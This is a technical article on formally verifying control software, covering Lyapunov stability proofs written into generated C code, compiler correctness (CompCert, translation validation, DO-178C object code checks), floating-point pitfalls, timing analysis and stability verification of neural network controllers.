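/*@ requires in_ellipsoidQ(Q1, vect_of_3_scalar(a, b, old));
    ensures  in_ellipsoidQ(Q2, vect_of_3_scalar(a, b, old));
    PROOF_TACTIC (use_strategy (AffineEllipsoid)); */
{ a = -0.1*a + 0.1*b; }
```

The last line of the comment tells the checker which theorem to apply.

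Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, first turns each contract into a logical formula and proves the trivial ones. It passes the rest to PVS, a theorem prover that normally needs a person to guide it. PVS had no theory of ellipsoids, so the researchers wrote a linear algebra library for it. The proofs rely mainly on two theorems, one for linear maps and one for merging ellipsoids. According to Jobredeaux, the first took more than 300 proof steps and the second about 1,200. People entered those steps only once, and scripts now apply the theorems to each new contract. Jobredeaux's checker, Genecheck, takes about 30 seconds per contract.

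The most important step is checked outside PVS, because the PVS library could not test whether Q − Q′ has a negative eigenvalue. A separate numerical routine with guaranteed error bounds makes this final check. Anyone relying on the proof must therefore trust that routine as well as Frama-C, PVS and the software that connects them. They do not have to trust Gene-Auto for the stability claim, because the checker compares the contracts with the C code that Gene-Auto produced.

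Wang and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of one gain in the diagram. The generator still produced code and annotations, but at the end of the cycle the ellipsoid extended to 57.9 along x₁, compared with 38.5 for the original, and the final check failed.

The generated function runs only one cycle, so a programmer still has to write the loop that calls it and connect it to sensors and actuators. The annotations also include an assumed input range, which someone would have to justify under DO-333.

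### A helicopter, a fault detector and a jet engine

The published demonstrations differ in how much of the process they cover:

| Controller | States of controller and plant together | Proof written into the code |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 4 | Controller alone; also the closed loop, without clipping |
| Laboratory helicopter with fault detector | 8, plus 6 in the detector | Closed loop, for a healthy and a faulty helicopter |
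| DGEN 380 turbofan | 16 | Controller alone (11 states) |

Wang and colleagues say they applied the tools to the controller of a bench-top model helicopter that turns about three axes and to an industrial controller for an unmanned F/A-18, but they give no results for either.

A later paper, *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (Wang, Esna Ashari and colleagues, 2013), adds a fault detector to the helicopter. This program predicts the measurements from the commands and raises an alarm when the actual measurements differ too much from the predictions. The goal is to show that the prediction error stays in a small ellipsoid when the helicopter is healthy, so that there are no false alarms, and remains bounded when an actuator has lost part of its power. The code generator writes a separate set of annotations for each case. The helicopter itself appears as ghost code, which exists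 only in the comments and never runs.

Ghost code can introduce its own errors. In the printed listing, the function for the healthy helicopter receives the state of the faulty one. If the full program contained the same mistake, the proof would describe the wrong plant, and tests would not reveal the error because they do not run ghost code. Engineers would have to review the plant model in the comments as carefully as the program.

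The largest example is a controller for a small turbofan for light jets with four or five seats. *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (Pakmehr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) starts from the manufacturer's controller, whose gains change with engine speed. The team first had to rebuild much of the model because it contained MATLAB functions that the generator did not support. The solver then could not find a Lyapunov function for the controller with a one-cycle feedback delay, so the team changed the controller by removing the delay. They reported that simulations showed no noticeable loss of performance.

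Because the gains vary, one ellipsoid had to work for a whole family of matrices, covering engine speeds from 85% to 106%. The theorem the team used requires every matrix in this family to be a weighted average of four corner matrices. They plotted each of the 30 varying entries and saw that every curve stayed between the limits set by the corners. These separate checks cannot show that the requirement is met, because a weighted average must use the same weights for all 30 entries at once. The proof for the engine and controller together, which did not go into the code, relies on calculations at four operating points.

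The resulting C file contains more than 560 ellipsoid matrices, and its last contract is numbered 544. At Genecheck's speed, checking the whole file would take about four and a half hours. The controller also ran on a test bench that combines the engine's real control computer with a simulated engine, and the shaft speeds followed their commands closely. This shows that the annotated code works, but it doesn't test the annotations, which are comments and don't affect how the code runs.

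None of these papers gives the share of proof obligations that the tools discharged automatically. For the fault detector, the paper says only that the existing checker can handle the annotations, because they are of the same kind as before. For the engine, it describes what remains to be proved but does not report that PVS proved it. Jobredeaux provides the strongest evidence of automatic checking, and that evidence covers the small examples.

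### Replacing real numbers with machine numbers

All of these proofs treat the program's arithmetic as exact. Jobredeaux outlines a remedy that keeps the method intact. For each assignment, a separate tool bounds the difference between the exact result and the computed one. If e is the resulting bound on the error in the state after one cycle, the final check has to leave room for it. Instead of Q′ fitting inside Q, it must fit inside (1 − η)Q, a slightly smaller ellipsoid, with

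η = 2re + r²e²,

where r² is the sum of the diagonal entries of P.

For the spring controller and the ellipsoid of Wang and colleagues, the check succeeds for η up to about 0.0000038, which allows an error e of about 0.00003 per cycle. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the error stays below 0.000004, so the proof still holds. The check would fail with a 16-bit fixed-point format that covers the range from −64 to 64, because its step is about 0.002. The controller might still be stable in that format, but this ellipsoid could not prove it. Jobredeaux did not build the scheme into Genecheck.

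A group at Mines ParisTech built such a tool. Maisonneuve, Hermant and Irigoin (2014), in *Preservation of Lyapunov-Theoretic Proofs*, take Feron's annotated program and replace each assertion with a similar one about floating-point numbers, keeping the order of the proof. They proved the underlying framework correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Maisonneuve (2015), in *Analyse statique des systèmes de contrôle-commande*, describes the translation in two stages, first of the constants and then of the functions. Both stages matter because a constant such as 0.499 has no exact binary form, so the program starts with a slightly different matrix, and its calculations then add rounding errors.

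For the controller alone, stability carried over without changes to the proof, but the closed loop was harder. Maisonneuve and colleagues discuss conditions under which it remains stable, but a companion report with the same main title, *Preservation of Lyapunov-Theoretic Proofs*, states that the constraints are too tight to show stability and that the original proof needs more leeway. The control engineer who chooses P would have to provide this leeway, but has no reason to do so when working with real numbers, where a proof with almost no margin is still valid.

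### Searching for the invariant in the code

A second line of work uses abstract interpretation to find an invariant automatically, so the engineer does not have to supply an ellipsoid. Abstract interpretation usually works with intervals, which are not enough for many linear controllers. In the spring controller, x₂⁺ = 0.01x₁ + x₂. An analyser that tracks only an interval for each variable must allow for the largest x₁ and the largest x₂ occurring together, so the interval for x₂ grows in every cycle without bound. An ellipsoid avoids this because it excludes that combination. Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues built an analysis for linear controllers around such ellipsoids in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*.

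In *Closed loop analysis of control command software*, Roux, Jobredeaux and Garoche extended this to the closed loop, for a linear plant and linear controllers with clipped signals. Clipping complicates the proof because it is not linear. They use the fact that if a signal v stays between -γ and γ, with γ at least 1, then clipping it to ±1 gives a value between v/γ and v. This range is narrow enough for a quadratic proof, but γ depends on the ellipsoid that the analysis is meant to find.

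Jobredeaux describes a search that deals with this circularity for a version of the spring example in which the mass follows a commanded position. A program tried different values of γ and of the multiplier in the S-procedure, calling a solver each time. It succeeded with γ = 3.1 after 2,605 calls, which took 279 seconds. The analyser, smt-ai, then used the shape of the resulting ellipsoid as a hint and established an invariant for all four states, in a way that remains sound with floating-point computation. So there is a closed-loop proof that tolerates rounding for a system very similar to the one on which the translated proof failed. This suggests that the obstacle was Feron's particular ellipsoid rather than the controller.

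### Which controllers this reaches

Nearly everything these tools prove automatically is about linear controllers, sometimes with clipping or similar bounded non-linearities, and uses quadratic Lyapunov functions. Many practical controllers are of this kind. According to Jobredeaux, checking time grows only in proportion to the number of lines of code, so system size is not the main obstacle.

The form of the Lyapunov function is a harder limit. In *Automated, Credible Autocoding of An Unmanned Aggressive Maneuvering Car Controller*, Wang and Féron (2013) tried the existing method on a controller that holds a car in a steady turn. It works for the first of the controller's two loops, which is linear. The second loop controls the speed of the wheels, and its invariant contains cosines and divisions. No ellipsoid rule applies to such an expression, so they wrote the annotations by hand, working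 backwards from the end of the program. The final inequality also contained a clipped signal, and they concluded that no single automatic procedure could decide it, so a person would have to guide a theorem prover.

The ReLU networks described earlier fall between these two cases. Their multiplications and additions transform an ellipsoid exactly as above, and ReLU(v) always lies between 0 and v, a bound of the same kind as the one for clipping. But the slack in each bound enlarges the final ellipsoid, and the quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues has 96 ReLU units, whereas the spring controller clips only one signal.

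None of these works reports a certified product whose approval relied on a stability proof in the code. The closest industrial use Jobredeaux mentions is Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation that proved some Airbus A380 software free of certain run-time errors. The computer scientist Jérôme Feret developed an analysis for Astrée that handles the linear filters in Airbus code by finding quadratic invariants. These invariants bound the filters' variables, which rules out overflow, but they do not involve the aircraft's motion.

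*Formal and Exhaustive Analyses of Numerical Intensive Control Software for Embedded Systems*, a 2017 funding proposal by Garoche, gives a likely reason. Companies often find that formal tools do not fit their certification practice, so they repeat the same verification by other methods, and the proof adds to the cost. Garoche reported some interest from industry, including a commitment from the maker of the DGEN engine, but wrote that developers rarely check high-level properties such as stability all the way through development. Under DO-178C, a company can already get its control laws accepted by analyzing the equations and testing the code. A stability proof in the source would save it money only if a certification authority accepted the proof in place of some of those tests.

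## From source code to binary

The compiler discards the contracts that Gene-Auto writes into a C program, so a stability proof about the source applies to the aircraft only if compilation preserves the proved properties. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a test campaign by Yang and others that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. The most dangerous defects cause miscompilation, in which the compiler turns a correct program into wrong machine code without a warning.

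### Code that no source line explains

DO-178C deals with this risk in paragraph 6.4.4.2b. Developers may measure structural coverage on the source code or on the machine code. At level A, however, if a compiler or linker adds code that they cannot trace directly to source statements, they must also verify that the added code is correct. A note limits this requirement to code with branches or side effects that are not apparent in the source. In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, Morton compares the paragraph with its 1992 version in DO-178B. That version already required the verification, but only in the body of the document and not in its list of objectives, and some companies resisted it. DO-178C made it a separate objective.

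The usual example is an array-bound check. When a program reads an entry of a ten-entry table, some compilers insert a comparison that jumps to an error handler if the index is too large. The source contains no such branch, so tests can achieve full MC/DC on the source without triggering the jump. Morton points out that developers have to find the check and confirm that it compares the right variable with the right limits, but they don't have to trigger the jump. It is better to design the program so that the index always stays in range than to write a test that forces it out of range.

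Finding the added code is harder. In 2002 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of aviation regulators, set out acceptable methods in a position paper, CAST-12. LDRA, the tool vendor that published Morton's paper, now calls CAST-12 defunct, but companies still use its methods. They may compare the whole program with its assembly listing by hand. More often they compile short samples that represent every construct the program uses, inspect the output, and verify whatever they cannot trace to the source code.

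AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016), published as an example, shows what this involves. It covers one version of GNAT Pro, a compiler for the programming language Ada, with one set of options and one family of PowerPC chips. The options include light optimisation and the removal of Ada's built-in checks, including those on array bounds. The engineers went through the Ada reference manual and wrote 344 code samples, 11 of which combine several features. They then looked for unexpected jumps and hidden calls in the assembly code.

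Integer multiplication and division produced no jumps, but A mod B, the remainder with the sign of B, produced four conditional jumps. One guards against B = −1, because dividing the most negative integer by −1 overflows, and the others handle operands of different signs. The engineers wrote five requirements for this added code, ran six tests, and confirmed in an emulator that the tests had executed every instruction. They did similar work for 48 cases in all, including shifts of an 8-bit number by eight or more places, and every test passed.

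One of the five requirements is wrong as printed. For 83 mod −13 it gives −18, while the test and the machine code both give the correct answer, −8. The error is therefore in the compiler's specification, and running the tests did not reveal it because the tester had not worked out the expected value from that requirement.

Morton names two weaknesses of sampling. Its results hold only for one compiler with one set of options, which discourages companies from updating a compiler even when they know it has bugs. Sampling also assumes that the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it occurs. AdaCore's 11 combined samples revealed no new problems, but they are few compared with the combinations in a real program. An automated comparison can cover the actual program instead. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes a tracing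 tool used on an Airbus control system, and the authorities accepted the process for level A.

Airbus avoids much of the uncertainty by turning optimisation off. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues describe a program drawn as about 3,600 diagrams, all built from a library of 145 symbols such as adders and filters. A generator turns each symbol into a fixed piece of C. Without optimisation, the compiler translates each piece into one of a few known instruction patterns, so engineers can verify each pattern thoroughly instead of checking every diagram after every compilation. The program runs more slowly, however, because it keeps writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

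### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that it translates correctly. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) state the theorem in *CompCert*. If the compiler produces code without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of that code is either one the source program allows or an improvement on one, in which defined behaviour replaces undefined behaviour.

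A program's observable behaviour is whether it stops, crashes or runs forever, together with the full sequence of its inputs and outputs. If the C source of a flight control program determines a command for each series of sensor readings, the compiled program sends the same commands in the same order. Compilation therefore preserves the program's semantics exactly and uses up none of the decrease margin.

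The proof follows the structure of the compiler, which works in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. For each verified pass, the developers proved that the steps of the translated program match those of the program before it, then chained the results. The proof runs to 100,000 lines and took six person-years.

The theorem's main condition is that the source program has no undefined behaviour. The C standard does not specify what happens when, for example, a program writes to the third entry of a two-entry array. Kästner and colleagues list three possible outcomes: the write hits unused memory, it overwrites the function's return address, or the compiler deletes it as useless. The theorem allows all three. Users therefore combine CompCert with an analyser such as Astrée, which can prove that the source contains no such errors.

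The proof also leaves out preprocessing, parts of the parser, the assembler and the linker, but this gap is small. According to Sewell and colleagues, the testing campaign that found 325 defects in other compilers found five in CompCert, all in its unverified front end. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the testers as saying they tested the 2011 development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. AbsInt sells the compiler, but the testers were independent of the company.

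A stability proof written into the code raises a subtler problem because its contracts bound internal variables, such as the spring controller's two stored numbers, rather than outputs. CompCert's annotation mechanism can deal with this. The programmer marks a point in the source and names some variables. In CompCert's theorem, the mark counts as printing their values, so the theorem guarantees that the values at that point are the same in the source and assembly code. The mark adds no instruction to the compiled program, only a note of which register or memory location holds each variable. Airbus used these marks to follow the inputs and outputs of each symbol. In principle, a mark at the end of each cycle would carry the ellipsoid condition into the assembly code in the same way.

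### Faster code and the first aviation approval

The proof lets developers turn on optimisation, and three groups have measured the gain. Two measured it on aircraft software, and Kästner and colleagues measured it on software that controls diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

| Program | Change compared with an unoptimised conventional compiler |
|---|---|
| Airbus trial, equivalent to a whole flight control program | Worst-case time per task down 10.6% on average, code size down 13.8% |
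| Technical University of Munich, fly-by-wire test aircraft | Execution time down about 50% |
| MTU, diesel engine controller | Worst-case response time down 28%, stack memory down about 40% |

The Munich figure comes from AbsInt's customer story *CompCert, StackAnalyzer, and aiT Take Off*. The institute's software had grown to about 125,000 lines, and unoptimised code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, had trouble meeting its deadlines.

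None of these comparisons shows that CompCert produces faster code than an optimising competitor. Even against the unoptimised compiler, the gains at Airbus were uneven. The time fell by only 3.8% for the slowest diagrams, which mostly wait for hardware, and by 2.0% for those with the least code. The old compiler sometimes generated better instructions. The Airbus trial also used version 1.9, whereas the CompCert project dates its full formalisation and proof of floating-point arithmetic to version 1.11, in July 2012. So the trial is good evidence about speed, but its compiler did not yet have the whole guarantee that a control law needs. The diesel controller provides little evidence about floating-point arithmetic, because its programmers mostly restrict themselves to integers.

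MTU qualified CompCert under a nuclear standard before 2018. Its first qualification in aviation came in early 2026, for the Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72, two turboprop airliners. For the first time, developers could claim credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that this credit lets proofs about the source replace some tests of the object code against its low-level requirements and some robustness tests. The qualification supplies the step that DO-333 requires between a proof about C code and the program on board. The next aircraft needs its own qualification, though AbsInt sells a kit of supporting evidence.

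### Checking a single compilation

Translation validation checks the compiler's output after each run and leaves the compiler itself unchanged. Sewell and colleagues applied it to seL4, a small operating system kernel whose C code had already been proved correct. An unmodified GCC had translated 9,500 lines of C into 11,736 ARM instructions at optimisation level 1.

Their tools convert the C code into a graph of assignments, branches and calls. A decompiler converts the binary into the same form and proves that each piece agrees with a formal model of the ARM instruction set. The two versions are then compared one function at a time, as Spinale (2025) explains in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*. The tool uses a solver to check whether they can start with equal inputs and equal memory but end with different results. If no such case exists, the binary version is correct.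 For a loop of unknown length, the tool looks for a relation between the variables of the two versions, then proves by induction that every pass preserves it. The search can use guesswork because a separate step checks whatever it finds.

Such a check could catch a mistranslation of the elevator limiter, whose source contains the line "if *cmd* is greater than *lim*, return *lim*". Suppose a compiler translates this as "skip the return if *cmd* is less than or equal to *lim*". The two agree for every ordinary number, but if *cmd* is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the binary returns *lim* and the source does not. A solver that handles floating-point numbers would report NaN as a counterexample. The binary is therefore not the program the engineers verified, although it happens to be safer here because it sends 10 or 25 degrees instead of NaN.

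Unlike CompCert, this method starts from the linked binary, so it also covers the assembler and the linker. It also works with the compiler a project already uses. Spinale writes that the seL4 developers did not switch to CompCert partly because of speed, and partly because CompCert's proof uses a different logic and a different formal reading of C, so it does not fit onto the existing seL4 proof. Sewell and colleagues still gave up some speed for their proof, since they could not verify every function in level 2 code, and level 1 code ran 15–20% slower.

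For flight control, the seL4 check's omissions matter more than its speed. The check leaves out hand-written assembly code and volatile accesses, the reads and writes that operate hardware directly. A flight control program uses volatile accesses to read its sensors and command its actuators. The graph operations that Sewell and colleagues list work on integers and memory, so the check would need to be extended to floating-point arithmetic to cover most control laws.

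The proof tool also needs maintenance. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced that the proof had been extended to the binary on a 64-bit processor. By September 2025 the tool needed updating for changes in seL4 and GCC. Spinale was rebuilding it and had finished the part that checks proofs but not the part that searches for them.

### Testing the binary on the target

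Tests on the flight computer exercise the compiler, assembler, linker and chip together, including any parts the proofs don't cover. MTU kept running its tests after switching to CompCert, first with a simulated environment and then on a real engine. The Munich institute connected its flight computer to a simulation of the aircraft.

The weakness is the number of inputs, and measuring coverage on the machine code does not always help. One of AdaCore's samples adds two numbers only if a flag is true. The compiler produced no branch, so the machine code always performs the addition, and a select instruction then picks the sum or the original value. A single test executes every instruction, whereas decision coverage on the source requires two tests. Morton favours measuring coverage on the object code but acknowledges that MC/DC is difficult to define there, and recommends a tool that shows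 source and object coverage side by side.

Tolerances also limit what tests can detect. If a test accepts any command within 0.1 degrees of the expected one, it will still pass when the compiler has changed only the last few digits.

### One formula, several results

A compiler can change those digits without containing a bug, if its options give it some freedom over floating-point arithmetic.

Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes ab + c and rounds once instead of after each operation. It is faster and usually more accurate, but it can break a proof about the source code. Suppose a program computes √(x² − y²) and earlier code ensures that x ≥ y ≥ 0. If the processor rounds both squares, the rounded x² is never less than the rounded y², so the difference can't be negative. But if the compiler fuses the second multiplication with the subtraction, the processor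 subtracts the exact y² from the rounded x². In 32-bit arithmetic, with x and y both equal to 1 + 1/4096, the result is about −0.00000006. Its square root is NaN, which the elevator limiter passes on to the actuator.

When GCC optimises for a chip with this instruction, it fuses operations unless the developer has selected a strict standard C mode. The option `-ffp-contract=off` prevents this fusion.

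**Extended-precision registers.** The original floating-point unit of Intel's PC processors has 80-bit registers, which hold 64 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the 32-bit format. An intermediate result keeps the extra digits while it stays in a register and loses them when the program stores it in memory as a 32-bit number. The expression (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 can therefore give 1 instead of the 0 it gives in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding an unrelated line to the program may change the answer by affecting which values fit into the registers.

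On such processors, GCC's options `-msse2 -mfpmath=sse` select newer instructions that round every result to the declared format. The weaker option `-fexcess-precision=standard` forces rounding only at assignments and conversions. The PowerPC chips in the Airbus and Munich computers have separate 32-bit and 64-bit operations, so they avoid the problem, but an old PC that calculates the expected test results may still have it.

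In another of AdaCore's samples, the source adds the same two numbers on every pass of an inner loop. The compiled code instead multiplies their sum by the number of passes before the loops begin, and the inner loop only counts. The result is identical because the numbers are 8-bit integers that wrap around at 256. With floating-point numbers, this reordering could change the result, and the C standard does not allow it.

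GCC keeps floating-point operations in the order written unless the developer chooses `-ffast-math`, or `-Ofast`, which includes it. These options are tempting for neural networks because they let the compiler split a sum of 64 products into four shorter sums to suit a chip that can do four additions at once. A network verifier that assumes one order of addition may then be wrong about the compiled program. The options also let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it could delete a NaN test that a programmer added to repair the limiter.

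CompCert cannot introduce any of these changes itself, because its theorem guarantees outputs that match an interpretation of C in which each operation rounds separately and in the written order. With other compilers, the compiler options are part of the evidence. How much those options matter depends on the program. The spring controller's proof tolerates several times the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves room for a different order or a fused operation, but no decrease margin can compensate for a NaN.

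### The remaining tools, the chip and the clock

CompCert produces assembly code, which a conventional assembler and linker turn into an executable. AbsInt's separate tool, Valex, compares the executable with CompCert's record of the assembly code. It checks that every compiled function is present with the right instructions and that variables have the right sizes, locations and initial values. For a neural network controller, those initial values would include the array of weights. As of 2018, Valex worked only for PowerPC. At MTU, another tool writes the program to the chip after Valex has finished.

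The Munich code also called a free mathematics library for functions such as the sine, and the institute planned to replace it because it did not meet the requirements for certified software. A ReLU network needs no such functions, but one with smooth activation functions usually needs them.

All these proofs also assume that the processor behaves like its formal model. The ARM model used for seL4 came from a project that proved a chip design, the ARM6, correct against its instruction set. According to Sewell and colleagues, the researchers validated the model against real hardware for later chips, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

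Neither CompCert's theorem nor the seL4 check covers timing, which stability depends on. In the toy plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u, with the command u = −1.05x and no actuator limits, the state shrinks to 5% of its previous value at each step if every command arrives on time. If every command arrives one cycle late, the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 2.5% per step, even though each command is computed exactly.

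Developers therefore need the worst-case execution time, the longest a cycle can take. They can't measure it reliably on a modern chip. A processor keeps recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, so how long an instruction takes depends on what ran before it. Airbus and the Munich institute use AbsInt's analyser aiT, which calculates an upper limit from the linked executable and a model of the processor. Airbus helped build the model for its own computer. An error in the model may make the calculated limit wrong.

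The analyser sometimes needs help from the programmer. In one Airbus example, the program converts a floating-point number to an integer and uses it as a table index. The analyser cannot determine the integer's range, so it has to assume that the program might read any address in memory, which makes the limit far too high or prevents the analysis from finishing. The programmer therefore adds an annotation stating that the integer lies between 0 and 9. CompCert carries the annotation through to the register that holds the integer, even in optimised code. The analyser does not check the stated range, so someone has to prove it separately.

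The execution time of a plain ReLU network is easier to bound than that of a controller with lookup tables. The quadrotor network of Hegre and colleagues performs the same multiplications in every cycle, and its loops have fixed lengths. They measured an evaluation time of about 6% of the cycle. This measurement is not an upper limit, but the limit could be much higher and still fit within the cycle.

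## Proving that a neural network controller is stable on the mathematical model

To prove a trained controller stable, engineers must show that every step shrinks the Lyapunov function V by at least the fraction κ, as they do for a conventional controller. But the network's thousands of weights come from training, so engineers have no design proof to carry over. Researchers instead apply solvers to the finished network. The resulting proofs apply to equations over exact real numbers, not to the compiled program.

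### Enclosing the network between straight lines

α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, encloses the output of a calculation between two linear functions of the state. Multiplications by weights and additions are already linear. A ReLU unit is linear too if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region. If the input v instead ranges from −a to b, the verifier uses the bounds

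αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ b(v + a)/(a + b),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve.

The toy loop from earlier can be worked through by hand. Its plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + u and its controller is the network u = 1 − ReLU(0.3x + 1) + ReLU(0.3x − 1). For states from 0 to 5, 0.3x + 1 is always positive, so the first ReLU returns its input unchanged. The second ReLU's input, 0.3x − 1, ranges from −1 to 0.5, and its output lies between 0 and 0.1x. The command therefore lies between −0.3x and −0.2x, and the next state between 0.8x and 0.9x. With V = x², this gives κ = 0.19, the exact margin found earlier for this range.

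Plain intervals fail here, as they did for the spring controller, because they lose the link between the command and the state, which the straight lines preserve. Intervals would put the command between −1.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 6. In a deep network, the verifier builds the lines backwards from the output, layer by layer, much as training software computes gradients, and one pass takes about as long as a gradient computation.

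On the full region from −5 to 5, both units change sign, and the best upper bound becomes x⁺ ≤ 0.85x + 0.25. At x = 1 this bound allows the state to grow to 1.1, although the true next state is 0.8. The verifier therefore splits the region at zero, and each half passes. This procedure, called branch and bound, keeps splitting the boxes that fail until all of them pass, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. Splitting helps because on smaller boxes the lines fit the curves more closely and more units keep a single sign.

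A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier can choose which side of a box to cut by multiplying each side's length by the slope of the bound in that direction and picking the side with the largest product. The number of boxes may still grow exponentially as state variables are added. Cutting every side into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six, and a trillion for the 12 that describe a drone's position, attitude and velocities.

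α,β-CROWN also has straight-line bounds for products, sines and many other functions. The plant can therefore be non-linear, and V can itself be a neural network, which the ellipsoid methods do not allow.

### The decrease condition inside a level set

V has to decrease only inside the level set V < ρ, but the verifier accepts only boxes, and a requirement that V decrease everywhere in a box would often fail in the corners. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that every state x in the box either has V(x) ≥ ρ or has a next state f(x, π(x)) that stays in the box and satisfies V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

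For the toy loop, the box could run from −12 to 12, with ρ = 81 and κ = 0.02. A state of 11 grows to 11.1, but V(11) = 121 exceeds ρ, so the state lies outside the level set and the check still succeeds.

The target state needs special care because both sides of the decrease condition are zero there. Suppose V = x² and the verifier encloses each square between straight lines on a box from 0 to h. The error is proportional to h², so halving the box reduces the error to a quarter but never removes it, and a box that touches the target never passes. The tutorial's sample code avoids this problem by accepting any violation smaller than one millionth. With κ = 0.1, V is then guaranteed to shrink only until it reaches about 0.00001, which in the toy loop means a state within about 0.003 of zero. This check proves that the state gets this close and stays there, but not that it converges to zero.

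Checks in continuous time leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. They describe the closed loop by a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), and the decrease condition is ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x). The gradient ∇V exists only where V is differentiable. In discrete time, designers can build V with sharp corners, for instance from absolute values, so that it is guaranteed to be positive everywhere except at the target. Li and colleagues explain that positivity is harder to guarantee when V is a differentiable network, so they exclude the states where V is below a small value c₁.

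The verifier then proves that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. It also proves that, where the level set meets the sides of the box, the motion does not point outward. So every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the small set in finite time and never leaves it. Li and colleagues say this "essentially" proves a region of attraction. The state could still circle inside the small set forever, so a full proof of stability needs a separate argument near the target.

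All this requires first finding a suitable V. Researchers usually train V together with the controller, by searching for counterexamples and adding them to the training data. In certified training, they also include the verifier's bounds in the training score, to favour networks that are easy to verify. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

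### Replacing each activation by a quadratic inequality

Other researchers keep the quadratic V of the conventional proofs and describe the activation functions by inequalities. The output η of a ReLU unit always lies between 0 and its input z, so

η(z − η) ≥ 0.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies this idea to linear plants. The controller computes its hidden values η from the measurement y by solving the equation η = φ(Wη + Uy), where φ is the activation function, and then returns the command Ky + Cη. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which each unit depends only on earlier ones. In general the units may form loops, so the equation could have several solutions or none. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that there is exactly one solution if replacing every entry of W with its absolute value gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue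 is below 1.

For the stability proof, a solver looks for a positive definite matrix P, which gives V = xᵀPx, and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit, such that for all x and η

V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) + Σ 2λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0.

For the actual network, the sum is never negative, so V must shrink by at least the fraction κ. This is the S-procedure again, with one multiplier per hidden unit. Once the weights and κ are fixed, the solvers used for linear controllers can find P and the multipliers without splitting the state space. One solution covers every state, however far from the target.

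However, the proof must hold for every function that satisfies the inequalities, and a function that always returns zero satisfies the ReLU inequality. If K is zero, the proof would have to cover a controller that does nothing, which is impossible for an unstable plant. The method fails on the toy loop for this reason. This failure is correct, because the method proves stability from every starting state and the loop diverges from states above 10. A linear term K that stabilises the plant by itself would avoid the problem, but only if the actuator had no limits.

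Calafiore and El Ghaoui acknowledge that an unstable plant with actuator limits needs a proof for a bounded region. Their example is the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with commands limited to between −1 and 1. They calculate, without using the matrix inequality, that a network with two ReLU units brings every state between −1 and 1 to zero in at most two steps.

Their worked example of the matrix method uses the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and two hidden units that feed into each other. The activation is a leaky ReLU, which halves negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero, so the inequalities no longer allow a controller that does nothing. The inequality they solve bounds a running cost of squared states and commands, which also implies stability. By their numbers, each step shrinks the state to at most 49% of its size. It actually shrinks to less than 2%, so the bound is very loose even with two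 units.

They checked the result in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The largest eigenvalue, which must not be positive, was about −0.00002, far enough from zero that rounding in the check should not matter. The theorem also assumes that the controller solves its hidden equation exactly. A real program has to stop after a limited number of iterations, and theirs needed up to 25 to reach a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰.

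### Dividing the proof between a solver and a theorem prover

A theorem prover such as PVS or Coq can reason about unlimited time but is weak at handling thousands of weights. Solvers for neural networks handle the weights well but are weak at reasoning about unlimited time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between them. The solver proves that the network has some property ψ, which involves only its inputs and outputs. The theorem prover then shows that the whole system is safe under any controller with property ψ, so it never has to handle the weights.

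The alternative is to calculate, step by step, every state the system could reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that do this rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. For the quadrotor of Hegre and colleagues, 300 steps last less than half a second.

Samuel Teuber and others had already divided a proof in this way. They checked the network with a solver called NCubeV and proved the rest with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Their guarantee also covered unlimited time, but they joined the two parts on paper, so no program checked that both used the same property. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, address this with a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the property once, and Vehicle translates it for the training software, a solver called Marabou and any of four theorem provers.

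Their introductory example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind, a problem that Boyer and others had solved for a conventional controller. At each step the wind speed w shifts by at most 1. The sideways position p changes by the car's sideways velocity v plus the wind, and a sensor measures the new position with an error e of at most 0.25. From the new reading s⁺ and the previous one s, the network computes a change in velocity:

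w⁺ = w + shift

p⁺ = p + v + w⁺

s⁺ = p⁺ + e⁺

v⁺ = v + π(s⁺, s)

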